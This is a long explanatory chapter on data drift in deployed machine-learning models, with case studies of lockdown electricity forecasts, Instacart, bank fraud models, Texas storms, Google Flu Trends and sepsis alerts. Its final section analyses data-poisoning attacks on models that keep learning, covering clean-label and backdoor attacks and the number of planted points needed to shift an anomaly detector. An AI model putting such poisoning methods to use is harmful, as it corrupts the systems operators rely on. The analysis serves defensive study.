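Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, obtained a similar result for New York City with a different method. They added a simple correction to the original forecast, based on the previous day's mobile-phone location data. From March 21 to the end of June, this reduced a neural network's error from 8.63% to 5.25%. Fine-tuning on new observations barely changed the error of the network (8.73%) or of two other kinds of model. One likely reason is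 that the forecasts began only two weeks after the state declared an emergency, so there was little lockdown data to learn from. Corrections that used the number of confirmed infections were less reliable and made one of the models worse.

In Melbourne, continued updating made a much larger difference. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, studied 13 groups of nearby buildings. They trained each model on three months of data, then either froze it or updated it with one gradient step after every hourly reading. For one group that used an average of 160 kilowatt-hours per hour, a frozen neural network's error rose from 18 before the first lockdown to 180 during it, while the updated version's rose only from 11 to 21. During the lockdown, the frozen network did worse than repeating the reading from a week earlier,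 which gave an error of 57.

The test put the frozen networks at a disadvantage, since they had only three months of training data and the one in this example was trained on data from early 2018. Conditions also differed between buildings, and for one of the 13 groups the best method overall was a frozen linear model whose error hardly changed in lockdown. Adding counts of pedestrians in nearby streets improved the best forecasts for only five groups, because the extra inputs could also lead a model to learn accidental patterns.

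Once a model had adapted, electricity use was sometimes easier to predict during lockdown than before it. In ten of the 13 groups, the best method made smaller errors during the first lockdown than before it. Prabowo and colleagues attribute this to steadier electricity use in half-empty buildings. They measured errors in kilowatt-hours, so lower consumption may also explain part of the improvement.

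### Groceries

Instacart, an American company whose workers shop for customers in local supermarkets, uses a model to predict whether a store has a given item. From mid-March 2020, shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, wipes, eggs and other goods. In *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (*Fortune*, 2020), Vanian reported that the accuracy of the company's availability measure fell from 93% to 61%. The engineers realized from the drop that they had to retrain the model.

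The model learned from records in which workers marked each item as found or not found, so the labels arrived quickly. During the pandemic, the company cut its training data from several weeks of these records to at most ten days. It also recalculated predictions every hour instead of every three hours and adjusted the model's settings. The hourly predictions used newer inputs, but the model could learn how the new shopping habits affected stocks only through retraining.

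Sharath Rao, the company's director of machine learning, described the shorter window as a tradeoff between the amount of data and its freshness. If "several weeks" meant 30 days, the formula for a drifting average implies, roughly, that a cut to ten days would be right if drift had become about five times as fast. The cut would also triple the influence of each new record, whether genuine or false.

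By June the measure had recovered to about 85%. The shorter window may have contributed, but the company changed several things at once, and stores may also have become easier to predict as panic buying eased. Vanian's account includes no comparison with a model that kept the longer window. Further shocks included the protests after George Floyd's death, which affected shopping and closed some stores within a week.

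Instacart later acknowledged that its model had trouble keeping up with rapidly changing stocks during the pandemic. In a later design, it split the prediction into three components, one of which represents an item's usual availability over 7 to 180 days. This design can retain a long-term baseline while the other components respond to recent events.

### Fraud checks and bank models

Many fraud models flag purchases that differ from a customer's habits, and in spring 2020 millions of customers changed their habits at the same time. In *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven reports that Amazon's most popular products changed within a few days. Products such as toilet paper, face masks and hand sanitiser, which many people bought in bulk, replaced the usual phone cases, chargers and Lego.

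According to The Batch's summary of the article, spending on power tools and gardening supplies used to trigger alerts in the fraud models of Featurespace, which supplies banks and insurers. Featurespace revised the models to treat these surges as normal. The need for a revision suggests that the models were either frozen or adapting too slowly. Bulk orders also broke another company's inventory-prediction system.

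False alarms can let real fraud through as well as annoy customers. In an invented example, a card company's investigators can check 100 purchases a day. On an ordinary day, 100 purchases get a high score, and 40 of them are fraudulent. If a lockdown adds 300 genuine purchases with equally high scores, the investigators will find only about 10 of the 40 frauds.

An adaptive fraud model learns about these false alarms fairly soon, but it learns about missed fraud only much later. This delay was a serious problem in 2020, when banks reported a sharp rise in fraud while their customers' behaviour was changing, according to *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. Teaching a model to tolerate unusual purchases would have made fraudulent ones harder to detect.

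None of these accounts gives rates of false alarms or missed frauds before and after March 2020, so they show that the problem occurred but not how large it was. The examples also come from companies with a product or reputation to protect.

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held around 88% of all UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that around 35% of these banks, or about nine, saw a negative effect on the performance of their machine-learning models.

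Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was economic upheaval, including rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which a lender lets borrowers postpone payments. This explanation fits credit models better than fraud checks. A borrower with permission to skip a payment is in a different position from one who simply fails to pay, so an old rule about missed payments may no longer hold. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too.

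The survey recorded only whether an effect was small or large, not how much accuracy or money was lost. The published results do not separate frozen models from adaptive ones. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed to check their models more continuously, because a test at a single point in time gives little information about performance after a change.

### Two winter storms in Texas

A natural disaster may affect one region for a few days, whereas a lockdown lasts for weeks and affects a whole country. A disaster can also damage the equipment that collects the data. Two winter storms in Texas show how such conditions complicate forecasting and learning.

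In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas. Over two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of service, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the organisation that oversees grid reliability, NERC. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, cut power to customers to prevent the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

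ERCOT (2021) reported that its load forecasts for February 2021 had an average error of less than 3%, both a day ahead and a few hours ahead. This figure excludes February 15 to 19, when ERCOT was cutting off customers, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the most important days. The exclusion is reasonable because meters record only what the grid supplies. During power cuts, that may be far less than people want to use, so an accurate forecast of demand could look much too high.

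The same records can harm an adaptive model. In an invented example, customers want 75,000 megawatts during an hour of extreme cold, ERCOT cuts 20,000, and the meters record 55,000. A model trained on this record would learn that extreme cold reduces demand, and would underestimate demand in the next cold spell. The effect would resemble poisoning with false labels, even though nobody had tampered with the data.

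NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, found that demand during the storm far exceeded the worst-case scenario in ERCOT's planning for that winter. Planning for a season is a different task from forecasting the next day's load, and retraining each night would not have fixed the error. In the days before the storm, weather forecasts helped grid operators predict the severe cold, according to FERC and NERC.

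During another sudden freeze in December 2022, ERCOT's short-term forecast underestimated demand by more than 13 gigawatts, which is more than the peak demand of the Houston area, as Fox 7 Austin's *Energy demand shatters ERCOT forecast* reported. Part of the problem was the weather forecasts used as inputs. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) explains that they had changed considerably from one run to the next and misjudged the cold front's timing and intensity.

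A load model can correctly relate temperature to demand and still fail if it receives the wrong temperature. The model may also have got that relationship wrong, because extreme cold is rare and it would have had few examples to learn from. The size of the error alone does not show how much came from the weather forecast and how much from the load model. Doug Lewin, an energy consultant, criticised ERCOT for making no visible progress since 2021. He pointed out that federal bodies had already told grid operators to hire more specialists in how weather affects demand.

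Whether ERCOT's load model was frozen or adaptive probably made little difference in either storm. The cold arrived so quickly that even a model retrained every night would have gained only a day or two of relevant records before the worst hours. Better weather forecasts, or examples from earlier freezes, would have helped more.

Two storms on one grid are weak evidence about natural disasters in general. Neither allows a direct comparison of frozen and adaptive models like the ones for lockdowns, and both happened several years ago. Other disasters bring further difficulties. When a hurricane brings down power lines, a missing meter reading may mean that a house has no power, its owners have left or the meter has broken. A model that finds damaged buildings in satellite images may be given images of building types or kinds of damage absent from its training data. It can learn from the new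 disaster only after someone has labelled some images, which may be too late for the rescue work.

### Brief and lasting shocks

After a short disaster, an adaptive model has the opposite problem, because it keeps using data from the unusual days after life has returned to normal. As an invented example without random noise, suppose a district normally uses 100 units of electricity a day, and a model forecasts each day's use as the average of the previous 27 days. A storm reduces daily use to 60 units for a week, and then use returns to 100.

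On the first day of the storm, the forecast is 40 units too high. By the seventh day it is still 31 too high, because only six of the 27 days in the window are storm days. When the storm ends, all seven storm days are in the window, and the forecast is 10.4 units too low. It stays that low for 21 days, then improves over another six as the storm days drop out of the window. The storm therefore distorts the forecasts for 27 days after it ends.

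Compared with a model that ignored the storm, this model makes 31 fewer units of error during the storm week and 249 more afterwards. For any temporary shock of this kind, the reduction and the increase are equal when the shock lasts 28 days, one day longer than the window. Learning from a shorter shock adds more error than it prevents, unless the operator can later remove what the model learned. The French tests covered 84 days after the start of the lockdown, long enough for continued learning to do more good than harm.

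The operator of the 27-day model has several alternatives. The table adds up the daily errors for each.

| What the operator does with the storm days | Total error during the storm | Total error in the 27 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Train on them as usual | 249 | 249 |
| Exclude them from training | 280 | 0 |
| Let a copy of the model train on them, then restore the original | 249 | 0 |
| Label them as storm days and estimate their effect separately | 40 | 0 |

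Excluding the days is simple, and it is the right choice if the records are misleading, as during the Texas blackouts. But it assumes that everything will return to normal. In Melbourne, electricity use did not fully return to its earlier pattern after the lockdown. If use in the example settled at 90 because some residents had moved away, a model that excluded the storm would start 10 units too high. The model that trained as usual would be nearly right, but only by luck. Restoring an old copy carries the same risk, so the operator should compare both versions with the first few normal days before choosing one.

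Labelling means adding an input that marks whether a day belongs to the storm. The model can then learn the storm's effect without changing its estimate for ordinary days, and it can keep effects that still apply, such as the effect of temperature. The low figure in the table assumes that the operator switches the label on from the first day and that one day is enough to measure the effect. Noisy data would require more days. The label also has to describe the situation well. Treating each lockdown day in France as a Saturday, a crude form of labelling, by itself gave worse forecasts than the frozen model.

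The operator can also store a separate storm model. If a similar storm comes, the stored model will be accurate from the first day, when an ordinary adaptive model has no data from the new storm to learn from. But if the next storm reduces use only to 85, the stored model's prediction of 60 will be 25 units too low, while the ordinary model's prediction of 100 will be 15 too high. A week of data is also too little to train a model with many parameters, so it is safer to store only the storm's estimated effect and keep the rest of the ordinary model. The Italian adjustment did this, and it became harmful once events in the two countries diverged.

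An operator can't know on the first day how long a shock will last. Running the ordinary, adapted and stored versions of the model side by side lets the operator put off choosing between them, and each version can be weighted according to its recent errors. This works better in a lockdown than in a storm, which may end before there are enough errors to compare.

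## Disease-tracking and hospital models in pandemics

A pandemic changes how people behave as well as how many of them are ill, so a model that estimates illness from behaviour can become less accurate. This happened to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from Google searches, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A hospital model can also become less accurate because the patients suddenly differ from the ones it was trained on. This may have happened in 2020 to a sepsis model used in many American hospitals.

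### How Google estimated flu from searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu through clinics that report what share of their visits are for flu-like illness. The network had some 2,700 clinics and recorded about 30 million visits a year, according to *When Google got flu wrong*, a 2013 article in *Nature*. Its results come out with a delay of one to two weeks. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day.

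In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues built a model from weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States, each divided by the total number of searches. They compared each search separately with the CDC's flu figures for nine regions and ranked the searches by how closely they followed those figures. Adding up the top 45 gave the best estimates for weeks left out of the fitting. Searches about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu, ranked lower. Including the 81st search, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse.

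The final model needed only two fitted numbers, β₀ and β₁:

logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*)

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that match one of the 45, and logit(*P*) means ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). If β₁ is close to 1 and both shares are small, doubling *Q* roughly doubles the estimate of *P*, whether the people searching are ill or just worried. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks that the researchers had held back for testing. But Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

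Flu Trends was a frozen model. It received new searches every day, but its list of searches and its two fitted numbers stayed the same until Google replaced them. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC researchers, describes annual updates. However, in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google engineers acknowledge only one update after the launch, made in 2009. They had not refitted the model every year because it seemed to be doing well.

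### The missed wave of 2009

Swine flu, a new strain of the H1N1 virus, reached the United States in spring 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured how far flu-like illness rose above its normal seasonal level. In the first wave, the rise in Google's national estimates was only 3% of the rise in the CDC's data. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

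Cook and colleagues found that people searched for complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, less than expected from the number of flu visits. Searches for these complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the original model's search volume. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC's figures closely, but the model gave them no special weight.

The outbreak was also out of season, unlike all those in the model's training data, and people may use different search terms when they fall ill in summer. Lazer et al. (2014) call the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector" in *The Parable of Google Flu*. Google had compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points, so some searches unrelated to flu were likely to match the flu season.

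The meaning of the CDC's figure may also have changed. It measures visits to the doctor, and Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms sought care more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. The number the model had to predict could therefore diverge from the true number of infections.

Google refitted the model in September 2009, adding data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 searches, only 11 of which were in the old one. Its correlation with the CDC's figures in the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original. But Google had fitted the new version to that wave, so the comparison doesn't show that it would have detected the wave in time. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the refit. Olson and colleagues found that the new version captured 74% of the rise in illness during the autumn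 wave.

Estimates can also have a large error despite a high correlation. Over the whole pandemic period, the original model's correlation was 0.91, yet its estimates were on average 1.4 percentage points too low. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, which they can do even when one is much lower than the other.

### The later overestimates

The refitted model later made the opposite mistake, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to Lazer. The largest errors came in the winter of 2012–13. Copeland and colleagues compared the model in use with the same model refitted on data from 2003 to 2012, and with a different method called elastic net. Elastic net gives each search its own weight and keeps the weights small, so a surge in one search has less effect. The table shows each model's estimate of the percentage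 of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Model in use | Same model, refitted | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

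Over these five weeks, refitting would have removed nearly half of the average overestimate, but it would not have corrected the timing. The CDC's figure peaked in the week of December 23, while the estimates from both versions of the model kept rising until mid-January. Elastic net came much closer to the CDC's figures, although Google's engineers chose it after seeing that winter's errors.

### Illness, searchers and the search engine

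A rise in illness does not by itself make the estimate wrong, because searches can rise along with the CDC's figure. But in 2009 each search corresponded to more illness than before, and in 2012–13 each corresponded to less. Both changes were real drift, though they probably had different causes.

Copeland and colleagues blame the overestimates on heavy news coverage, which they think led worried people to search for flu. The system already filtered out sudden spikes in searches, since most spikes caused by news lasted three to seven days, but the filter did not remove a surge that lasted all winter.

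The 2009 refit may have made this problem worse. Searches containing the word "flu" made up 2% of the original model's search volume and 38% of the new version's. Someone who has just read a news story about flu is more likely to search for "flu" than for "pnumonia", a misspelling the original model relied on. Although the refit helped in one unusual year, it could have made the model more sensitive to news in later years. Google published no test of this.

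Lazer doubts that news was the main cause and points out that the same version had worked during the panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This is weak evidence, because Google had fitted that version to data that included the bird flu panic and the first months of swine flu. Lazer's stronger argument is that the estimates were already more than 50% too high in 2011–12, before the winter of heavy coverage.

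Lazer suspects that changes to Google's search engine caused the model's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone with a general question about flu to search for treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" would return possible diagnoses. Searches about flu treatments, and about telling flu from a cold, correlated closely with the model's errors. The timing of the changes also fits, but the evidence is indirect because Google made many other changes to its search engine (86 in June and July 2012 alone).

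Comparing Google with another search engine could have helped separate the two explanations. News coverage would have raised flu searches on both, whereas a new Google feature would have raised them only on Google. Outsiders could not examine the model because Google kept its list of searches secret. It did so because anyone who knew the list could have distorted the estimates. When a newspaper printed one of the searches in 2008, traffic for it immediately increased. Lazer found no sign that anybody used the list to distort the estimates.

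### Correcting the estimates with CDC data

The CDC published new flu figures every week, so Google could have found and corrected errors in Flu Trends quickly. Lazer shows that from 2009 to 2013 even a simple projection from earlier CDC figures and the time of year was more accurate than Flu Trends. The projection's average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two and correcting for the size of Flu Trends' recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23.

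This correction worked because the errors persisted. If Google's estimate was two points too high one week, it was probably still too high two weeks later. EDF's researchers applied a similar correction to their frozen electricity model, but it helped little in the first month of lockdown, when demand changed from day to day.

Santillana (2014) proposed going further and making the whole model adaptive, so that it selects search terms automatically and is refitted each week as new CDC figures arrive. Weekly refitting should also offer some protection against false searches. An attacker could flood Google with searches but could not easily change what doctors report to the CDC, so refitting would gradually reduce the weight of the affected search terms.

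Google switched Flu Trends to elastic net regression in autumn 2013 and added a step to reduce the effect of news coverage. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the next season's estimates were closer to the CDC's but still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and that the peak was about 30% too high. They also warned that reducing the estimates whenever flu is in the news could hide a real epidemic that gets heavy coverage. Flu Trends stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

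### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses said there were too many. The model, which predicts sepsis, is part of the patient-record software that the American company Epic sells to hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6.

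In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the number of alerts had really risen. They collected scores from four hospital systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned each hospital's data to the week of its first COVID-19 case.

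Between the third week before the first case and the third week after, the hospitals' combined number of patients a day fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts a day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, but the smaller ones varied more.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this explains only part of the higher share. Even if all 3,525 patients who disappeared from the count had been healthy enough never to cause an alert, and nothing else had changed, there would still have been 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whose records the model scored as more like sepsis.

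If COVID-19 patients developed sepsis as often as their scores implied, the drift was virtual and the extra alerts were correct. If COVID-19 caused fever and abnormal test results without the expected sepsis, this was real drift, and more of the alerts were false. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study does not show which case occurred. Nothing indicates that the model changed during these months, so it was probably frozen.

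Correct alerts could also have become less useful. Many hospitals designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, which may need different treatment from COVID-19. Staff also had less time to respond because so many patients were seriously ill.

### Watching the share of patients with alerts

The weekly figures can show whether simple monitoring would have given an earlier warning than the nurses' reports. Each week's figures are daily averages, and the shares below are alerts divided by patients.

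| Days from first case to start of week | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 to −7 (eight weeks) | 10,001–10,364 | 863–983 | 8.5–9.6% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

The share left its earlier range in the week starting on day 7, and the number of alerts left its range a week later. The number of patients had already dropped below its range in the week of the first case, which would have given the hospitals a reason to check their models.

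An alarm for any week outside the earlier range would go off too often. Even if nothing changes and the weeks vary independently, the ninth week has a two-in-nine chance of falling outside the range of the first eight. A stricter rule raises an alarm only when a figure is more than three standard deviations from its average over the first eight weeks. The upper limit for the share is then 10.3%, so that alarm still comes in the week starting on day 7. The limit for the number of alerts is 1,047. The following week's 1,042 alerts are just below it, so that alarm comes only in the week starting on day 21.

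Staff could have seen the higher share once the week of days 7 to 13 ended, about two weeks after the first case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The share is quick to calculate because it requires no labels. However, in the week of the alarm, it rose only because there were fewer patients. The alarm would have shown that the hospitals' patients had changed, but someone would still have had to check whether the alerts were correct.

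The signal would be less clear in a single hospital. The 24 hospitals averaged about 420 patients each, of whom about 38 had an alert on a normal day. At that size, chance gives the daily share of patients with an alert a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Averaging over a week would reduce this to about 0.5 if the days were independent, but many patients stay for several days, so the true figure is between 0.5 and 1.4. In one such hospital, a rise from 9% to 10.6% could easily be chance, but a rise to 15% probably would not be. Formal drift detectors also have to balance false alarms against delay.

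### Slow drift in hospitals

Hospital models also lose accuracy without a pandemic, as in the earlier example of changed diagnosis codes. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them, without updating them, on patients from later years. Sepsis predictions worsened most. On patients from 2017–2019, the old model's AUC was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those years. Predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator worsened less.

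To show what this could mean on a ward, the researchers considered 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The models flag anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Patients tested | False alarms among 89 without sepsis | Missed cases among 11 with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

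The old model flagged about 38 in every 100 patients instead of the expected 32. That increase built up over most of a decade, while the Epic model's alerts rose by 11 per 100 patients in about six weeks. A slow decline leaves time to retrain, though medical-device rules may restrict how freely a hospital can change a model. A slow decline is also easier to overlook, because no month looks much worse than the one before.

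Retraining on all the data up to 2016 helped, but the model trained on 2017–2019 data gave fewer false alarms. A hospital could not have used that model at the time, because training it requires outcomes from the period it is predicting. Guo and colleagues also tried several methods designed to learn patterns that stay the same across years, but none worked consistently better than ordinary retraining.

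Some models remain stable even in a pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested frozen models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. For sepsis, the AUC stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 at both hospitals through 2021. But at the general hospital, the share of patients flagged for sepsis rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, even though sepsis was no more common. The rise began before COVID-19. At the other hospital, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes, the share stayed close to 13%.

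The number of alerts can rise while the AUC stays stable. If every score goes up by the same amount, the ranking of patients doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but more patients exceed the alert threshold. The researchers suggest that the general hospital's scores rose because its patient records came to contain more observations. But records also grew at the heart hospital, without the same effect.

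The German results are probably better than a hospital would see in use. The researchers, several of whom worked for the company that developed the models, tested them on old records and made each prediction at the end of the patient's stay, when the most information was available. Their yearly averages could also hide a surge of only a few weeks, like the one in the American hospitals.

### The second version of the Epic model

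Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. It calculates a new score every 15 minutes from 66 inputs, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted model on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area between August and October 2024. The model ran without showing alerts to staff. Eleven weeks is too short to measure drift, but the study shows how much a model's apparent accuracy depends on the method of measurement.

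When the researchers counted each hospital visit once, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They also tested the assumption that staff would mute further alerts for eight hours after each one, so that an early false alert could block a correct one a few hours later. Under that assumption, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

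Other hospitals have obtained better results. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of four hospital systems that found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per visit and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. At a hospital that had adjusted the model to its own patients, the figures were 0.89 and 0.84. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the second version is probably an improvement. However, no study cited here compares the two on the same patients.

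A hospital that tracks such a model over time has to use the same measure throughout, since switching measures could look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. For patients who never develop sepsis, the per-visit measure uses the highest score of the whole visit, so a longer stay makes a false alarm more likely. If a pandemic fills a hospital with patients who stay for weeks, the per-visit AUC could fall even though each prediction is as accurate as before.

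## How poisoned data shifts a model that keeps learning

Unlike the lockdowns, storms and epidemics described so far, data poisoning is deliberate. How far an attacker can shift a model depends on what they know, how much of the data they supply, whether they control the labels, and what kind of error they want. Researchers make different assumptions about these points, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

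### What an attacker knows and controls

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) study a detector that keeps learning from network traffic. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the model's exact state at every moment, but can only send new records, not change old ones. They grant the attacker this much knowledge because of the computer security principle that a system should be safe even if outsiders know how it works.

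Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assume a less informed attacker, who knows only 10% of the original training data for a classifier that sorts programs into harmful and harmless ones. The attacker therefore has to experiment on a substitute model and hope that the real one makes the same mistakes.

Assuming a fully informed attacker makes sense when proving a limit on the damage, because the limit then also holds for attackers who know less. The assumption is less useful for judging how likely an attack is, since few outsiders know the state of a company's model after each new record.

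The attacker's share of the data matters most in the records the model learns from. In the malware study, analysts can inspect only a limited number of programs, 500 in most of the experiments, so they choose those that a drift detector ranks as most unusual. The operator then adds these to the training data. A planted program that looks unusual is more likely to be chosen, so a small share of the incoming programs can become a large share of the new training records. Yang and colleagues assume that every added program is planted, which isolates the effect of poisoning but is close to a worst case.

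Their analysts also label every program correctly, so the attacker can contribute only programs that really are harmless. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. It can still work, because the model may learn a false association between an incidental feature and the label from correctly labelled records. In other studies, the attacker can choose the labels. The card company from the first section faces a mixture, because its investigators assign some labels and others depend on which transactions cardholders dispute.

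*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's overall performance, from attacks that change its predictions only for chosen cases. The operator of a fraud model would probably notice an indiscriminate attack once enough labels arrived, but an error confined to one kind of purchase might barely affect the overall error rate. In a backdoor attack, the error appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

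### Scattered records and coherent patterns

Korycki and Krawczyk divide the poisoning of data streams into two kinds. In an instance-based attack, the attacker scatters unrelated false records through the stream, with wrong labels or altered details. In a concept-based attack, the false records form a coherent pattern that could pass for a real new trend, such as fifty mislabelled purchases of similar amounts from one type of shop.

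Noise filters may catch some of the scattered records, but they are less likely to catch a coherent group, because each record in it has neighbours like itself. Korycki and Krawczyk expect coherent groups to do more harm, but also to require much better knowledge of the real data. They hold that scattered records do not set off false drift alarms. This is plausible only while such records are few, since many drift detectors monitor the model's error rate, which enough wrong labels would raise.

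They warn that poisoned data can make a model adapt to a change that never happened or adapt too slowly to a real one, as the first section described. A needless adaptation also uses the operator's time and computing power, first to retrain the model and later to repair it. During a real change, enough contradictory records can stop the model from learning the new situation at all.

Poisoning can also waste the time experts have for labelling. Many systems ask experts to label only the records that seem most informative, and planted records can seem informative because they appear to come from a new pattern. Suppose investigators can check 100 purchases a day and 60 of the ones selected for them are planted. Even if they recognise all 60 as false, they can check only 40 others, so a real change in fraud will take longer to show up in the labels.

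Some authors use "adversarial drift" in another sense, to mean the change in incoming data that results when attackers study a classifier and then evade it (e.g. Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018, *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*).

### Dragging a running average

Kloft and Laskov's detector is simple enough to allow exact results. It uses no labels. It treats each record as a point in space and keeps a running average, called the centre, of the points it has accepted. If a new point is within a distance *r* of the centre, the detector accepts it and updates the average. Otherwise it raises an alarm and does not learn from the point. The attacker tries to move the centre so that the detector will accept a particular point that now lies outside the radius.

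The radius *r* limits how far any one point can move the centre. An accepted point is at most *r* from the centre, so if it makes up 1/*n* of the average, it moves the centre by at most *r*/*n*.

Suppose the detector has learned from *n* honest points, keeps all its data, and then receives *i* planted points in a row. The first planted point makes up 1/(*n* + 1) of the average, the next 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. The total shift is therefore at most

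*r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≤ *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Each planted point has less effect than the one before, because the average covers more and more data. To move the centre by *D* radii, the attacker needs at least about *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with *D*.

A detector that keeps everything adapts ever more slowly to real changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse one with a fixed memory. For each point it adds, it removes a point's worth of the current average, which amounts to exponential forgetting. Every planted point then has the same weight, 1/*n*, and the largest possible shift is

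*r* × *i*/*n*

Removing a randomly chosen old point gives the same result on average. With *n* = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of planted points:

| Shift of the centre | Planted points needed if the detector keeps all data | Planted points needed if it forgets at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2*r* | 221 | 200 |
| 1*r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3*r* | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

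Forgetting greatly reduces the number of poisoned points an attacker needs for a large shift, but hardly changes the number needed for a small one. If the detector remembers 100,000 points instead of 1,000, the attacker needs a hundred times as many at every distance, though the detector also adapts more slowly to real changes, as explained in the earlier section on windows.

Kloft and Laskov treat a sliding window, which drops its oldest point, as essentially equivalent to exponential forgetting. However, applying their assumptions step by step to a window of 1,000 points gives a shift of 3*r* after only about 1,670 planted points. The first points to leave the window are legitimate ones from around the old centre, so the average soon loses the data that kept it there. The points in this window are also about 500 steps old on average, compared with 1,000 for the detector in the table.

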